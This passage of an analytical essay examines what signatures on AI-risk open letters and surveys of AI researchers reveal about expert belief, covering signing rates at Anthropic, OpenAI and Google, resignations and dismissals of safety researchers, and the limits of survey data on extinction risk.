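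Company support also invites the charge of self-interest. Critics suspect that big AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, or to bring in rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Many employees own shares, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell stock to the public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counters the critics with months of reporting on dozens of people inside the companies, who see models that the public does not. The reporters found them increasingly frightened.

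That is reasonable evidence of sincerity, though readers have to trust the reporters' account. The same week, a group of companies led by Microsoft published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI later signed that letter, as Willison noted, which would be odd if the company were trying to shut out smaller competitors.

Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. In its own statement, it said it had never wanted a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on companies that train their models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business, so the charge of self-interest fits Anthropic somewhat better than OpenAI. Anthropic's staff could still have been sincere, since people can believe in a policy that also benefits them.

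Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that a company that stops alone only falls behind its rivals. This position is consistent, but it also means that the executives who signed did not commit their companies to anything.

### What the signing rate says about everyone else

Most employees did not sign. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask calculated that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed (546 of 5,567), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google (199 of 10,219). Mowshowitz reproduced these figures.

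These figures are rough. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, which relies on what people write in their profiles and includes salespeople, recruiters and other staff who do no research. If half of OpenAI's employees did no technical work and none of that half signed, about 6.7% of the technical staff would have signed. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, so he may have counted someone listed as "Google DeepMind, Google" twice.

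The figure for Google has a bigger problem because it counts signers from outside DeepMind, such as those in Google's cloud business, against a headcount of 10,219 that Mowshowitz read as DeepMind's. The rate would be about 0.1% if measured against Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees.

As with the Google letters, even an exact rate would not show how many employees agree, because many who agree never sign. If nobody signs without agreeing, the calculation is simple:

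share who agree = signing rate ÷ chance that someone who agrees signs

OpenAI's signing rate of 3.3% implies that 66% of the staff agree if each person who agrees had a 5% chance of signing, but only 6.6% if that chance was 50%. The table gives the implied share for all three companies, based on Trask's figures.

| Chance that someone who agrees signs | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
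| 5% | impossible | 66% | 38% |
| 10% | 98% | 33% | 19% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 19.6% | 6.6% | 3.8% |

The first entry for Anthropic is impossible because it would require 196% of the staff to agree. At least 9.8% of the Anthropic employees who agreed must have signed.

Anthropic's signing rate was three times OpenAI's, but the share of staff who agree with the letter could be the same at both companies. Nobody has measured how likely employees who agree are to sign, and that likelihood probably differs between companies. If 60% of the staff agreed at each company, the observed rates would mean that about 16% of those who agreed signed at Anthropic and 5.5% at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may have heard about the letter from more colleagues, or felt more comfortable signing once their chief executive had done so.

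The formula also breaks down if some people sign without agreeing, for instance to please a manager or fit in with their team. The chance that someone who disagrees signs anyway then has to come into the calculation:

share who agree = (signing rate − chance that someone who disagrees signs) ÷ (chance that someone who agrees signs − chance that someone who disagrees signs)

If OpenAI staff who agree have a 5% chance of signing, as before, and nobody who disagrees signs, the estimated share who agree is 66%. That estimate falls to 57.5% if 1% of those who disagree also sign, and to 15% if 3% do. If both groups are equally likely to sign, we can't infer anything about agreement from the signing rate. For this reason, the 97% of OpenAI staff who signed the November 2023 letter, when many had jobs and money at stake, did not necessarily all agree with it.

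There is little evidence that employees were pressured to sign in July 2026. More than 90% of Anthropic's employees had not signed by the first evening, even though their chief executive had, so not signing was evidently easy. The 267 anonymous signers could not have impressed their managers unless they told them they had signed. Anonymity makes signing less risky, but it also removes one reason to sign insincerely.

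The overall signing rate can't be used to estimate what senior researchers believe. Mowshowitz observed that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed, and thought the organisers had concentrated on them.

### What some signers did next

Jacob Coxon, who had signed as an Anthropic employee, resigned in early September. In a post announcing his departure, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, that "neither company is acting responsibly". Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before. Even so, the post had more than 115 million views within days.

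Coxon gave up much more by resigning than he had by signing. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

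His resignation is therefore strong evidence that he meant what he said. It reveals less about Anthropic's conduct, since he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

Two other signers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have an alignment plan that would make superintelligence act as its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

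Hubinger's post gave a numerical estimate, which his signature in July had not. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took the post as either a public relations blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear. The marketing explanation is hard to believe, because a company about to sell shares gains little when a senior researcher says it has no plan for its most serious problem. But the estimate is Hubinger's own, and although Kratzer and Hadfield signed the same statement, nothing they wrote suggests that they share it.

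By early October OpenAI had dismissed three more of the signers, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

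The researchers disputed this account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

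Chan reports nothing that connects the dismissals with the July statement, which OpenAI had endorsed and more than 300 of its other employees had signed. Safety researchers were particularly likely to sign it, and their work brings them into contact with outside evaluators, so it is not surprising that all three signed. The dismissals could still affect future letters. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their departure had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and the next letter may not have the company's support.

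## Whether insider letters track expert belief better than open-signup letters

Unlike an open-signup letter, an insider letter keeps out most people who know little about AI. But neither kind gives people a way to register disagreement, and signers may not believe everything in the text. Soon after the pause letter of March 2023, two MIT researchers asked some of its signers for their own views.

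### What early signers of the pause letter believed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers, including AI researchers, law professors and chief executives.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and some doubted that it was the right step. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signer had not read all of it.

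They signed anyway because they thought companies were developing AI too fast, a view every signer in the study shared. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The signers' worries ranged from misinformation and job losses to people's attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. Counting these signatures as support for a six-month pause, or as evidence that the signers feared extinction, would have been wrong in most cases.

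The study is small, and about three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute. Signers with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. The participants were also early signers, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally. The thousands who found the web form later may have been more frightened or less well informed, and the study cannot show which.

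The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" also differed widely, but that statement is shorter and its requests are more modest, so they had much less to disagree with than Vardi did. Their signatures are probably a better guide to whether they accept the text. But this advantage comes from the wording, and an open-signup letter could be just as short and modest.

### What surveys of AI researchers find

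Surveys also count people who disagree. Two large surveys of AI researchers seem at first to contradict each other about how many fear a catastrophe.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and they sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the impact on jobs (7.1%). Karanam, a member of the team, reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry.

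The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10%, but the true total may be lower because the team could put one answer into as many as three categories.

The comparison with industry is also weak evidence about frontier labs. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included government staff and people from all kinds of companies. If the two groups were equally likely to answer the question, 3.4% of the smaller group would be only about 30 people.

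The other survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded in October 2023. The questions in this table asked for probabilities. Every respondent got the last question and one of the other three, chosen at random.

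| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| AI that beats humans at every task has extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |

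The second row shows how rough these numbers are. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% was only slightly higher for the narrower question, at 51% compared with 47%, but that was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The two surveys' results differ so much mainly because their questions were different. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction but is certain that AI will spread false information may well name misinformation as their main worry. That person would be among the 97% in the first survey who did not name existential risk, and would match the median in the second.

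Answers to another question in the AI Impacts survey fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh in "extreme" concern.

The probabilities researchers gave are more useful for judging a letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", because its signers said that dangerous acceleration was possible, not that it was their greatest worry. If close to half of AI researchers gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance in 2023, the concern behind the letter was already common outside the labs.

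Not all respondents who were concerned about AI wanted it to slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 39% chose faster, and the rest preferred the current speed. A letter that asks for a slowdown will therefore miss some people who take the danger seriously.

### How far to trust the surveys

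O'Donovan and colleagues criticised the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They thought asking for a probability hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. They also pointed out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Grace and colleagues accept part of this, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. They cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 0.38%. So expert belief, even when measured accurately, may be a poor guide to the risk.

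Worried researchers may also have been more likely to answer the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that AI safety researchers probably were, but says there are too few of them to matter much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These people had little reason to join a survey to push a view on the subject, so their answers are good evidence against the charge that committed worriers produced the result.

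AI Impacts also compared its 15% response rate with a 4% rate for the rival survey. O'Donovan's team reported 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire.

None of these rates is high. If 15% of the people invited took part and 47% of those gave at least a 10% chance, the share of all invited researchers who would have done so could be anywhere from 7% to 92%, depending on how the other 85% would have answered. The signing rates for "Pacing the Frontier" leave a similarly wide range. The survey is still much better evidence about the people who didn't respond than the letter is about those who didn't sign. Most of those who ignored the survey invitation did not know that it concerned extinction, so their views on extinction can't have had much effect on whether they responded. People who ignore an open letter have often read it, so their views may be the reason they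 didn't sign.

The figures are also getting old. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and promised the results soon, but does not appear to have published them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that asked 241 AI models the question, still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more recent opinions from 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these answers can't show whether fear of extinction has grown since 2023.

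Nobody appears to have published an anonymous poll of frontier-lab staff. That would be the most direct way to check an insider letter, since employees could agree or disagree with the text without their employer finding out. For now, outsiders have to infer how lab employees are likely to differ from other experts.

### Who works at a frontier lab

Selection effects, the distortions that arise when people who answer or sign differ from those who do not, can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI Impacts researchers. Slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap,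 but people who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

Several selection effects apply to frontier labs, and they push in different directions:

- Some people join a lab because they worry about AI. Anthropic's founders set out to make AI safe, and the big labs all employ safety researchers. This makes staff more worried than other experts.
- Others join because they expect AI to become extremely powerful, while people who think it is mostly hype have less reason to apply. In the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues, 5% of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So this effect probably increases both fear and enthusiasm.
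- The most worried people may refuse to work at a lab, or may leave. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the "world is in peril", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Coxon followed in September. Departures like these make the remaining staff less worried on average, and a letter open only to current employees loses those signatures altogether.
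- Employees have careers and shares to protect. This discourages them from signing anything their employer dislikes, and may also make them reluctant to believe that their own work is dangerous. Both make staff look less worried.

Some evidence indicates how these effects balance out across industry as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

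Field's survey had at most 18 respondents from industry, so the small gap it found between industry staff and academics doesn't mean much. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much wider. That gap is also uncertain, because most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, but it suggests that a person's job within a lab may matter more than whether they work at one.

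Almost half of the launch signers of "Pacing the Frontier" worked at Anthropic, the lab most likely to attract people who were already worried about AI risk. The letter's more than 1,300 signatures therefore probably reflect opinion among Anthropic's staff and other labs' safety teams better than opinion among frontier-lab employees in general. They are even less representative of AI researchers as a whole, most of whom could not sign.

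### How the wording changes who signs

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open-signup letter that asked for much more than lab employees did the following summer. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety wrote about it in its newsletter.

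Very few of the signatories worked at frontier labs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in the companies' leadership. Nobody from Meta or xAI had signed, though the signatories did include Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

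By its launch day nine months later, "Pacing the Frontier" had been signed by 1,054 employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, about 70 times as many. The milder wording must explain part of the increase, since someone can fear superintelligence and still think a ban is unworkable. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, criticised the October statement for not explaining how a ban would work, but in July he signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an OpenAI employee.

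The two letters differed in more than wording, so wording can't account for the whole gap. AI had advanced considerably by July, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the later statement. Its organisers also specifically sought lab employees, while the October letter was open to everyone. We therefore can't conclude from the signatures that only 15 people at the three companies wanted a ban.

Those 15 signatures nevertheless reveal more about their signers than 15 typical signatures from July. OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first companies affected by such rules, as SiliconANGLE (2025) observed, and no senior colleague had made signing easier by doing so first. In this case, insiders' names on an open-signup letter are better evidence of strong concern than those on an insider letter. What a letter asks for, and whether the signer's employer approves of it, can matter more than who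 is allowed to sign.

A text can also attract signers with opposing views on AI. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Anyone can sign through a web form, and more than 1,000 people had done so by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

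The signers include Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. Soares also signed, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and an advocate of open models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

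They could all sign because the statement accuses Anthropic of not living up to its own warnings, and a reader doesn't have to believe the warnings to agree. Someone who believes them can object to the race, while someone who thinks they are exaggerated can object that Anthropic uses them to win customers and favourable regulation. A signature therefore shows that the signer distrusts Anthropic, but is almost no evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. Signatures on the same organisation's Statement on AI Risk were much better evidence of that, because people who thought the risk of extinction was negligible had little reason to sign it.
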